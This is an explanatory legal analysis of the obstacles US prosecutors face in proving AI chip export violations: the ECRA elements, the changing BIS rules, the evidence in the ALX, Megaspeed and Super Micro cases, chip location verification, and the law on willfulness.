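# Legal and practical obstacles to convicting AI chip smugglers

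## What a US prosecutor must prove

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced processors, without the license that US law requires, to buyers the US government wants to deny them to, most of whom are in China. The United States began to restrict the trade in October 2022, and federal prosecutors have since charged a series of alleged schemes that ran through front companies and transit countries such as Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. Few of the schemes have ended in a conviction for the export offense itself, partly because prosecutors must prove both a destination and a state of mind, and partly because much of the evidence and many of the suspects are outside the United States.

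The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 makes it a crime to willfully violate the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), punishable by up to 20 years in prison per count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations, issues export licenses and investigates violations.

### The chips and where they may go

An AI accelerator is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which training and running an AI model requires. The accelerators at issue here are mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs): the A100, the faster H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell family. Data centers install them in servers and link the servers together, often by the thousand.

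Owning such a chip is not a crime, and neither is selling one inside the United States. Whether exporting one requires a license depends on the chip's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The destination can therefore determine whether exporting the same H100s is legal or a felony.

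The list of restricted routes has changed several times. BIS notified Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022 that certain chips would need a license for China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. It added the requirement to the EAR that October with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and the chip controls took effect on October 21, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). A second rule, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the controls to more chips and countries. The table uses the EAR's country groups. D:1 is for national security concerns, D:4 for missile proliferation, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

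| In force from | Where a license was needed | Chips | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, 2022 | China, including Hong Kong | A100, H100 | BIS widened the rule in 2023 |
| November 17, 2023 | Macau and most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5; also companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Group D:5 | A100, H100; H200 and Blackwell once on sale | The 2025 rule replaced the country list on paper; BIS restored it in November 2026 |
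| January 13, 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Every country, with exceptions | All four | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it on November 19, 2026 |
| January 15, 2026 | No change of countries, but licenses for China became easier to get for the H200 and slower chips | A100, H100, H200 | Still in force; BIS still presumes denial for Blackwell |
| November 19, 2026 | The 2023 countries, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | All four | Still in force |

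The third row needs some explanation. The Biden administration issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in its last days, with compliance generally due on May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce it but left its text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that exporters could not be sure during that time which parts still applied. One dispute was whether sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries needed a license. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that they did, but officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap in the rules, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

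In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews license applications for H200-class chips, but exporters still need a license. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chips go from the United States to China or Macau and the exporter meets a list of conditions. It still presumes that it will deny applications for chips that would reach China from a third country.

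Shipments of these chips to China have needed a license throughout, while shipments to Malaysia or Thailand mostly have not. Much therefore depends on the last leg of the journey. A dealer who sent H100s to a genuine Malaysian buyer in 2024 normally committed no violation, but a dealer who knew the chips would go on to Shenzhen did. BIS changed the rule for later shipments with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so an unlicensed export to Malaysia can now be a violation wherever the chips end up. This should make cases about those shipments simpler to prove, but it doesn't help with earlier ones.

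### The elements of the offense

A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime, meaning each of the separate facts that make it up. An ordinary ECRA case has four: the item was on the control list, someone exported, reexported or transferred it in a way that needed a license, there was no license, and the defendant acted willfully. The best public account of how prosecutors prove the first three is by Fayhee, Dunlap and colleagues (2013), in *Export Control Laws*, a Justice Department bulletin for its own attorneys. It predates ECRA and covers the earlier statutes, but the control list and licensing system work in much the same way today.

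The prosecutor must first prove that the item was controlled. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods with technical specifications for each, and a Commerce Department licensing officer, usually with an engineering background, can testify that the chip matches an entry. The jury must be free to disagree. Two federal appeals courts reversed convictions in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) and *United States v. Wu* (2013) because the trial judges had treated the government's own classification as settled. Both cases concerned military goods under a different statute with much vaguer categories, and in *Wu* the government classified the goods only after they were exported. Classification is easier to prove for AI chips because BIS defines the controlled ones by published performance thresholds, which anyone can compare with the maker's data sheet.

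The prosecutor must next prove that the goods were exported, reexported or transferred in-country. An export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. The Squire Patton Boggs summary, *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), shows that the first chip rule already covered all three. The rule also extended US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad with US technology, which matters because Nvidia has its accelerators manufactured largely in Taiwan. A licensing officer can explain which destinations needed a license on the date in question. Proving the real destination is harder, and prosecutors rely on air waybills, export filings, messages, bank transfers and sometimes the machines' serial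 numbers. In the case against the operators of ALX Solutions, a California company, the complaint cites about $1 million from a company in China, although the shipping papers named recipients elsewhere.

Some conduct that sounds like smuggling falls outside this element. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company therefore did not break the export rules merely by training a model on chips in a Malaysian data center. Since November 2026, a supplier has needed a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides such companies with computing power above a set threshold.

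The absence of a license is usually the easiest element to prove. The same officer searches the department's database and reports that the defendant never obtained one. One trial judge suggested in 2005 that having a license might be a defense for the accused to raise, but prosecutors treat the lack of one as something they must prove. Fayhee and colleagues warn prosecutors not to forget this element at the end of a case that otherwise looks won.

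The last element is willfulness, which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A message discussing the ban would be direct proof, but prosecutors more often ask the jury to infer knowledge from behavior, such as false labels or invented customers. In the ALX case, they can also point out that the defendants formed the company 20 days after the license requirement began. Any one of these facts may have an innocent explanation.

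The offense is broader than these four elements suggest. Section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Penalties*, also makes it a crime to willfully attempt a violation, to conspire to commit one or to aid and abet one. The unlawful acts it lists include making false statements in export documents, dealing in goods while knowing that a violation is about to occur, and engaging in any transaction with intent to evade the rules.

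A case in Florida shows how prosecutors use that breadth. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against four people over four alleged exports through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of the exports allegedly delivered 400 A100s to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate lot of 50 H200s. Prosecutors also charged the stopped shipments, and they based the ECRA counts partly on the provision about intent to evade, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *United States Government Steps Up Prosecutions Of Illegal Export Of Supercomputing Technologies* (2025). To prove an attempt, the government must show where the defendants meant to send the chips, but it does not have to find them in a Chinese data center. Having the stopped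 chips also helps the government, but an attempt case depends even more heavily on what the defendants intended.

### Criminal and civil standards

To convict, the jury must find each element proved beyond a reasonable doubt, so strong evidence on three elements does not make up for weak evidence on the fourth. If jurors are certain that the chips reached China but think the defendant may honestly have believed the Malaysian paperwork, they must acquit on the ECRA count.

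BIS can instead bring a civil case on the same facts. The civil part of section 4819 omits the word "willfully", so the agency can prove a simple unlicensed export without showing what the exporter knew. A few of the other listed acts, such as evasion, require knowledge or intent by definition. The exporter is entitled to an agency hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that such hearings use the preponderance of the evidence standard, meaning more likely than not.

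For each violation, the statute allows BIS to impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke licenses or bar the company from exporting, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Civil and criminal cases often proceed at the same time, and some matters end in a civil settlement with no criminal charge.

### Who does what

BIS has its own criminal investigators. Under section 4820 of the statute, they can issue subpoenas, search and seize goods, run undercover operations, execute warrants and make arrests. The section also lets BIS check after a shipment that the goods are where they should be. BIS cannot prosecute, so it refers criminal matters to the Justice Department.

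Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, also investigates smuggling and customs offenses, and the FBI tends to join cases that touch on foreign intelligence. The Florida investigation was run jointly by Homeland Security Investigations, BIS and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the Pentagon's investigative arm.

Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Each federal district has a US attorney, whose office takes the case to court. A section of the Justice Department's National Security Division in Washington specializes in export control and commonly supplies a second prosecutor, as it did in Florida.

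### The stages of a case

| Stage | What happens | How an alleged scheme can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Agents follow up a tip, a detained shipment or a failed end-use check (a visit to confirm that goods are where the papers place them) | Agents cannot establish where the chips went or who knew, or BIS settles the matter as a civil one |
| Complaint | An agent swears to facts that give probable cause, and a magistrate judge can then order an arrest | Prosecutors withdraw the complaint, or fail to get an indictment |
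| Indictment | A grand jury, hearing only the prosecution's side, decides whether there is probable cause | Prosecutors leave out the ECRA count and charge something easier to prove |
| Arrest | The defendant comes before the court | The defendant stays abroad as a fugitive, and the trial cannot begin |
| Plea or trial | The defendant admits one or more counts, or a jury decides | The plea is to a lesser count such as smuggling, the judge dismisses the case, or the jury acquits |
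| Sentence | The judge sets the punishment and any forfeiture | An appeals court later reverses the conviction |

The order of charges, arrests and pleas varies. In the Florida case, the indictment came first and the arrests followed within a week. The ALX case began with a complaint in August 2025. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation into at least $160 million worth of chips, one defendant signed a plea agreement in October 2025, weeks before prosecutors filed complaints against two others. A single alleged scheme may therefore include one person who has admitted guilt and others whom the law presumes innocent. Complaints and indictments require only probable cause, so neither is proof of guilt.

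Export cases are also slow. The 2013 bulletin describes the case of Susan Yip, who bought US goods for customers in Iran and did not normally travel to the United States. Investigators worked on the case for four years before an undercover agent persuaded Yip to fly in. Yip pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence. At that pace, a chip investigation opened in 2023 would produce its first arrest in 2027. The Florida case moved faster, but all four defendants were living in the United States.

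## Proving where the chips ended up

The paperwork for an export usually covers only the trip from the United States to the first foreign recipient. The exporter files a declaration listing the goods, the destination and the consignee (the intended recipient), and the carrier issues a waybill for the same trip. A recipient who plans to reexport the chips illegally is unlikely to file anything about it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that BIS require notice whenever someone exports or reexports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership.

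The consignee is often a freight forwarder, which moves goods for others and has no use for the chips itself. When it books the next flight, a different carrier may issue a new waybill that describes the cargo differently. That waybill stays in Malaysia or Singapore, and a US prosecutor may have to request it under a treaty.

Investigators can also lose track of chips before they leave the United States, as two of the cases in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) illustrate. In the Florida case, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a real-estate deal, acted as the buyer of GPUs meant for China. In the Texas case, they allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a brand that did not exist. Nvidia's sales records would trace the chips only to the US buyer, and the export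 records might describe a different product.

### Evidence beyond the first buyer

| Evidence | What it can show | An innocent account |
|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Whether the customer and the equipment were at the declared address on the day of the visit | The customer had moved, or the equipment was in storage, under repair or at another site |
| Serial number | Which buyer first received a particular machine; a match in China proves that it arrived | A later owner resold the machine without the defendant's knowledge |
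| Freight records | That a shipment went from one place to another on a certain date | The onward shipment held different goods |
| Payments | Who paid for the goods | The payer was financing or renting equipment that stayed outside China |
| Messages | What the parties planned or believed | They were discussing another deal, or a plan they later dropped |
| Photographs | What equipment was in a room, or who met whom | The picture shows different machines, another place or an earlier date |

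Prosecutors normally combine several kinds of evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Holland v. United States* (1954) that circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which jurors infer another fact, is no different in principle from a witness's testimony. A jury can therefore find that chips reached China even if no witness saw them there. But an innocent explanation that fits all the evidence leaves room for reasonable doubt.

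A serial number found in China is the closest thing to direct proof, because it ties one machine to one sale. But someone has to see the machine to read the number, and US agents can rarely do that inside China. The number on the outside of a machine is also not fully reliable, because stickers can be swapped. The largest chip smuggling case so far concerns people associated with Super Micro Computer, a California server maker that prosecutors have not charged. According to EconoTimes, the indictment cites a December 2025 recording in which a broker and others allegedly swapped serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection.

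Inspections can mislead in either direction. Inspectors may find an empty room that has an ordinary explanation, or a full room that does not hold the right machines. Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummy servers.

Buyers often also sign end-use certificates promising that the goods are not for China. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which the defendants allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and signed false certificates. A certificate records only what the buyer promised, so it becomes useful to a prosecutor once other evidence shows that the promise was false.

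### The ALX Solutions shipments

According to the complaint against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions, a $28.4 million invoice named a customer in Singapore, but a check at the address found no such company. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes at least 21 shipments to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received no payments from the companies it was supposedly exporting to, but it received many from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including one of $1 million in January 2024.

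This is good evidence that the declarations were false. A defense lawyer could say that the Singapore customer had closed or moved before anyone visited, but company registration records and a lease would normally show whether it had. The lawyer could also point out that a freight forwarder never pays for the goods it carries, so the lack of payment from one is weak evidence. But someone must have paid for tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs, and the payments investigators found came from Hong Kong and China.

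A false declaration can be a crime in itself, but it does not establish where the chips went. EconoTimes notes that the declared destinations did not require a license at the time, so exporting without one was illegal only if the real destination was China. The Justice Department's account does not trace any ALX chip to a particular building in China. A jury would have to infer the destination from the false customer, the source of the money and the messages on the defendants' phones. The department says those messages discussed sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law.

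The messages matter most here because they cover the part of the route missing from the other evidence. Without them, it would be plausible that a Hong Kong company was buying servers for a data center in Malaysia. Even with them, the defense could argue that a message about one shipment is not evidence about the other twenty, and prosecutors would have to connect the messages to the specific exports they charged.

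Prosecutors did have another way to prove that a license was necessary. The 2023 rule also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, so for the later shipments prosecutors could try to prove who the true buyer was instead of where the chips ended up. The bank records would then come much closer to proving the element itself. Because of a later guilty plea in the case, prosecutors did not need to put these arguments to a jury.

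### The gap in Megaspeed's inventory

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

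The difference is 50,000 GPUs, about 37% of the imports. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that these GPUs are worth roughly $1.7 billion and have the same computing power as about 111,000 H100s.

Bloomberg and Nvidia counted in different ways, however. Bloomberg took its import total from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data compiled by a commercial firm, according to the version that Crypto News Navigator reposted. Customs data can count a machine twice if it enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia, or if a replacement arrives for a faulty unit. Nvidia counted equipment on site, so its figure would leave out anything in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Megaspeed could also have resold some machines to another company in the region, which would normally have been legal for most of that period.

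Timing explains at most part of the gap. One batch of Blackwells arrived only a month before Bloomberg published, but most had arrived more than six months earlier. Yet Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited.

That last observation is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. More than half of the imported GPUs were reportedly Blackwells, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older ones. If the 86,000 GPUs in the catalogue included only a few thousand Blackwells, about 80,000 would have to be older models, more than Megaspeed had imported. The visits and the catalogue therefore probably cover different dates or sites, unless "more than half" refers to the GPUs' dollar value rather than their number. A defense lawyer would raise this discrepancy early in cross-examination.

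Nvidia said that it had inspected the data centers several times and that all the chips were accounted for. Megaspeed denied any diversion, and Bloomberg itself found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Megaspeed may have diverted goes as low as zero.

Even a perfectly measured gap would show only that 50,000 GPUs were not where someone expected them to be. It would not show which GPUs were missing, when they left or where they went. To build a criminal case, investigators would need to compare the serial numbers of the imported machines with those on site, list the missing ones and trace at least some of them to China. They would also have to connect a defendant to those machines.

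In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore's police have found no offense but are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

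On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a case in which they allege that Megaspeed facilitated diversion to China, though they did not charge the company. The evidence described in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) consists of messages and photographs. Some photographs show two defendants together in 2025, which helps prove that they knew each other but not where any server went.

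### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Chinese customers and Chinese money are weaker evidence of smuggling than they may seem, because Chinese companies have generally been free to rent chips that stay outside China. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that such rentals still faced restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists.

Some of these arrangements are very large. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that TikTok's Chinese parent was working with a firm called Aolani Cloud to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Megaspeed leased capacity to Alibaba. A cloud company with such a customer would receive large payments from China, and its staff would exchange messages with Chinese engineers about how many GPUs were ready. A smuggling scheme could produce much the same bank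 records and messages.

Evidence about a data center can help show whether the chips are there. A B200 draws about a kilowatt, so 36,000 of them running at full load need about 36 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a company claims to operate that many in a building with a 5-megawatt supply, most of them must be switched off or somewhere else. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, the Super Micro indictment similarly alleges that the buyer, "Company-1", had nowhere to store or use the quantities it was ordering.

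Ownership can matter as much as location. Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company, and changed hands twice in 2023, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China. If investigators could prove that Megaspeed's real headquarters or ultimate parent was Chinese, exports to it after November 17, 2023 would have needed a license even if every GPU had stayed in Malaysia.

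The November 2026 rule makes fewer of these rentals lawful. It requires a license when a data center provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, based on Nvidia's published specifications. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, and that an existing data center may also need a license when its use changes. Operators already above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS made an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use.

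Prosecutors may still have trouble with older rentals. In the rule, BIS made statements about the legal status of past deployments that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. A defendant charged over a rental from 2024 could cite BIS's earlier position that renting out computing power was not an export.

### Charging the plan

Prosecutors can avoid part of the problem by charging conspiracy or attempt, neither of which requires proof that the chips arrived. A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and it can be complete before any chip leaves a warehouse. An attempt requires the intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it, such as handing the goods to a carrier with false papers.

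The Super Micro indictment alleges a scheme to divert servers worth $2.5 billion, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China through brokers. A jury could convict the defendants of conspiracy without deciding what happened to the other $2 billion worth. In their own case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege more exactly that 74 of 130 servers entered China.

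Ting-Wei Sun, a broker and former Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in the US case, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. An insider's testimony can fill gaps in the shipping documents, although the defense will tell the jury that the witness hopes for a shorter sentence. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

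Prosecutors must still prove that the defendants intended the chips to go to China, so they depend heavily on messages, recordings and cooperating witnesses. Someone who works alone cannot be guilty of conspiracy, and an agreement with an undercover agent does not count unless there is another real participant. If the messages mention only a customer in Malaysia, a defendant can admit to every shipment and still deny any plan to supply China.

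A conspiracy conviction also leaves the number of smuggled chips uncertain, because prosecutors can prove that the defendants agreed to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers without proving how many of those servers are now running in China. Plea agreements sometimes provide these details. In the Texas case, Epoch AI relies on the plea agreement for its statement that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

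### Verifying a chip's location

If a chip could report its own location, prosecutors would have to infer less. CNAS recommends software that lets the owner prove a chip is not in China. For example, a trusted server could send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away.

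A chip's quick reply to a server is strong evidence that the chip is near that server, provided nobody has extracted the chip's secret key. Network congestion can delay a reply as much as a long distance does, so a slow reply proves very little. To show that a chip is in China, investigators would therefore need it to reply quickly to a server in or near the country.

CNAS expects the feature to reveal which devices were smuggled and which exporters were responsible. This is most plausible for chips that keep responding. A smuggler could disconnect a chip from the internet, and the lack of a response could have many of the same innocent explanations as Megaspeed's missing GPUs. Investigators would at least know which chip had stopped responding and when, so they could ask its last known owner about it.

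CNAS also suggests that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export licenses. That would help prosecutors more than the technology alone, because an owner who failed to provide the proof would breach the license wherever the chip was.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic inspections would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners can move things before an inspection unless it is random or at very short notice. The alleged sticker swap in the Super Micro case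 supports this objection. Announced inspections would give prosecutors little that end-use checks do not already give them.

The industry questions whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

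The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills for the package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Days later, another senator was still urging colleagues to pass export-control legislation (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Even if the act passes in December, Commerce could wait until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

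### Licensing the first leg

The other remedy, the license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, has been in force since November 19, 2026. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company that resells servers to another Malaysian company may need a license.

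If ALX had made its 21 shipments of controlled chips under this rule, the waybills to Singapore and Malaysia and a search of the license database would have been enough to show unlicensed exports, unless an exception applied. That evidence would all have been in the United States, and prosecutors would not have had to trace the chips any further. They would still have had to prove willfulness.

The main exception, for buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, applies only if the exporter reports the transaction. A smuggler could set up a US parent company on paper, and the dispute would then be about where its headquarters really was. Investigators can look into that without leaving the country, but they would still need evidence beyond the company's official documents. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit. The rule is interim and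 open for comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still revise it.

Smugglers may also change their routes. The rule does not add Taiwan, through which the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent servers, although the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries. Some smugglers will apply for a license. If BIS approves a shipment to a data center in Johor and the chips later disappear, prosecutors who can show that the applicant lied can bring charges over the false application. But to prove that the chips went to China, they will need the same freight records, bank transfers and messages as before.

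## Proving that the defendant knew the export was illegal

Even when prosecutors can trace a server to China, they must prove that the defendant acted willfully. Ignorance of the law is usually no defense, but Congress limited ECRA crimes to willful violations, so an exporter who honestly believed that a shipment was legal has not committed an ECRA crime.

A jury therefore has to decide what the defendant knew about both the shipment and the law. A defendant who thought the servers would stay in Malaysia did not know the fact that made the export illegal, and one who knew they were going to China but had never heard of any restriction did not know the export was illegal. *Nvidia Chips, China, and What Prosecutors Have to Prove* (Charles, 2026) lists the questions a former export-control prosecutor would ask about an alleged diversion, the last of which is what the people who arranged it knew.

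### Knowing that the conduct was unlawful

In the leading case, *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the defendant had other people buy pistols in Ohio, filed off the serial numbers and sold the guns on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's license. This behavior suggested that he knew the sales were illegal, but prosecutors had no evidence that he had heard of the licensing law. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three, holding that "willfully" in the gun statute required him to know that his conduct was unlawful, but not which law it broke.

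The Court had required more proof of the defendant's knowledge in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Ratzlaf owed money to a casino and bought a series of cashier's checks for under $10,000 each, because banks had to report larger cash transactions. The Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that he knew splitting up the payments was illegal. It had taken a similar view of criminal tax cases in *Cheek v. United States* (1991). In *Bryan*, the Court explained that it had been stricter in these cases because the tax and banking laws were technical enough to catch people whose conduct seemed innocent.

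Defendants in export cases argue that prosecutors should have to prove that the defendant knew about the license requirement. They say export rules are more like banking rules than gun laws, because selling servers abroad is an ordinary business and whether a sale needs a license can depend on a performance threshold or a country list.

Appeals courts have mostly not required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew which specific rule the export broke. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a conviction under the Iran sanctions. It held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew of a licensing requirement. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *United States v. Roth* (2011). Roth, a Tennessee professor, took data from a military drone project to China after a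 university official had warned that it was controlled. The court held that prosecutors did not have to show he knew the data was on the government's list of military items. The Fourth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Bishop* (2014), in which a State Department employee had shipped ammunition to Jordan.

None of these cases was about ECRA. But the sanctions and arms-export statutes also punish "willful" violations, and prosecutors used the sanctions statute to enforce the EAR for years before Congress passed ECRA. Courts therefore have good reason to give "willful" the same meaning in all three statutes.

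*Pulungan*, the riflescope case in which the Seventh Circuit rejected the government's classification, is harder to reconcile with the other cases. Pulungan wanted to send the scopes to Indonesia and lied about their destination. Prosecutors argued that the lies showed guilty knowledge, but Pulungan apparently believed that a US arms embargo on Indonesia was still in force when it had already ended. The court ruled that trying to evade a nonexistent embargo did not prove that he knew the scopes needed a license.

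The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and Georgia, reversed a firearms-export conviction in *United States v. Adames* (1989) because the evidence showed at most a negligent failure to look into the legal requirements. But *Adames* is older than *Bryan*, and the same court applied *Bryan*'s definition to the federal anti-kickback law in *United States v. Starks* (1998).

In most chip cases, either reading would probably lead to the same verdict, because a person who invents a Thai customer to get around "the ban" is unlikely to have some other law in mind. The choice matters more when the defendant was hiding something else. Suppose an exporter undervalues a shipment of H100s to save the buyer some import tax. The exporter knows that the invoice is illegal but may think the export is legal. Justice Scalia argued in a dissent in *Bryan* that if defendants need not know about the law they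 are charged with breaking, it is hard to say which other law they must know they are breaking. A defense lawyer would ask the judge to tell jurors that they can convict only if the defendant knew the export itself was illegal.

### Deliberate ignorance

Jurors may treat a defendant who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as having known it, under a doctrine called conscious avoidance or willful blindness.

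The Supreme Court set out the modern test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for US patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Although this was a civil patent case, the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, and criminal courts have used its test since.

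The table applies the test to a dealer who sells H100 servers to a new customer. The last row uses the EAR's wider definition of knowledge.

| State of mind | What the dealer did | Does it count as knowing about China? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The customer said the servers were going to Shenzhen, and the dealer sold them | Yes |
| Conscious avoidance | The dealer thought China very likely and told the customer to keep the destination out of every email | Yes, if jurors find both the belief and the deliberate act |
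| Recklessness | The dealer saw a substantial risk of diversion and sold the servers anyway | Not in a criminal trial |
| Negligence | The dealer never thought about the destination, although a careful dealer would have | Not in a criminal trial |
| Knowledge under the EAR | The dealer thought China very likely and sold the servers without asking | Yes in a BIS civil case, but not by itself in a criminal trial |

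The EAR define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness from a person's willful avoidance of facts or conscious disregard of known facts, so it does not have to show that the exporter did anything to stay ignorant. BIS also publishes a list of red flags, such as a customer whose business has no use for the product, and expects exporters to resolve them before shipping. An exporter who ignores a red flag may be liable for a civil penalty, but a prosecutor would have to meet the stricter *Global-Tech* test.

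It can be hard to tell deliberate avoidance from a lack of curiosity. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), the Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction of a landlord accused of aiding a gambling business in a rented house. He may have had suspicions, but he had not done anything to avoid learning the truth. A chip dealer who merely asks no questions could make the same argument. Prosecutors would answer that when an experienced dealer who normally asks every buyer about the end user skips the question once, the omission is deliberate.

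Prosecutors often charge conspiracy, where conscious avoidance also has limits. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, lets jurors rely on conscious avoidance to find that a defendant knew a conspiracy's unlawful aims, but not that the defendant intended to join. Courts have said less about people who avoid learning the law itself. The Third Circuit held in *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010), a tax case, that deliberate ignorance of a legal duty can count as willfulness. That reasoning would help prosecutors against an exporter who refused to let a lawyer review a deal.

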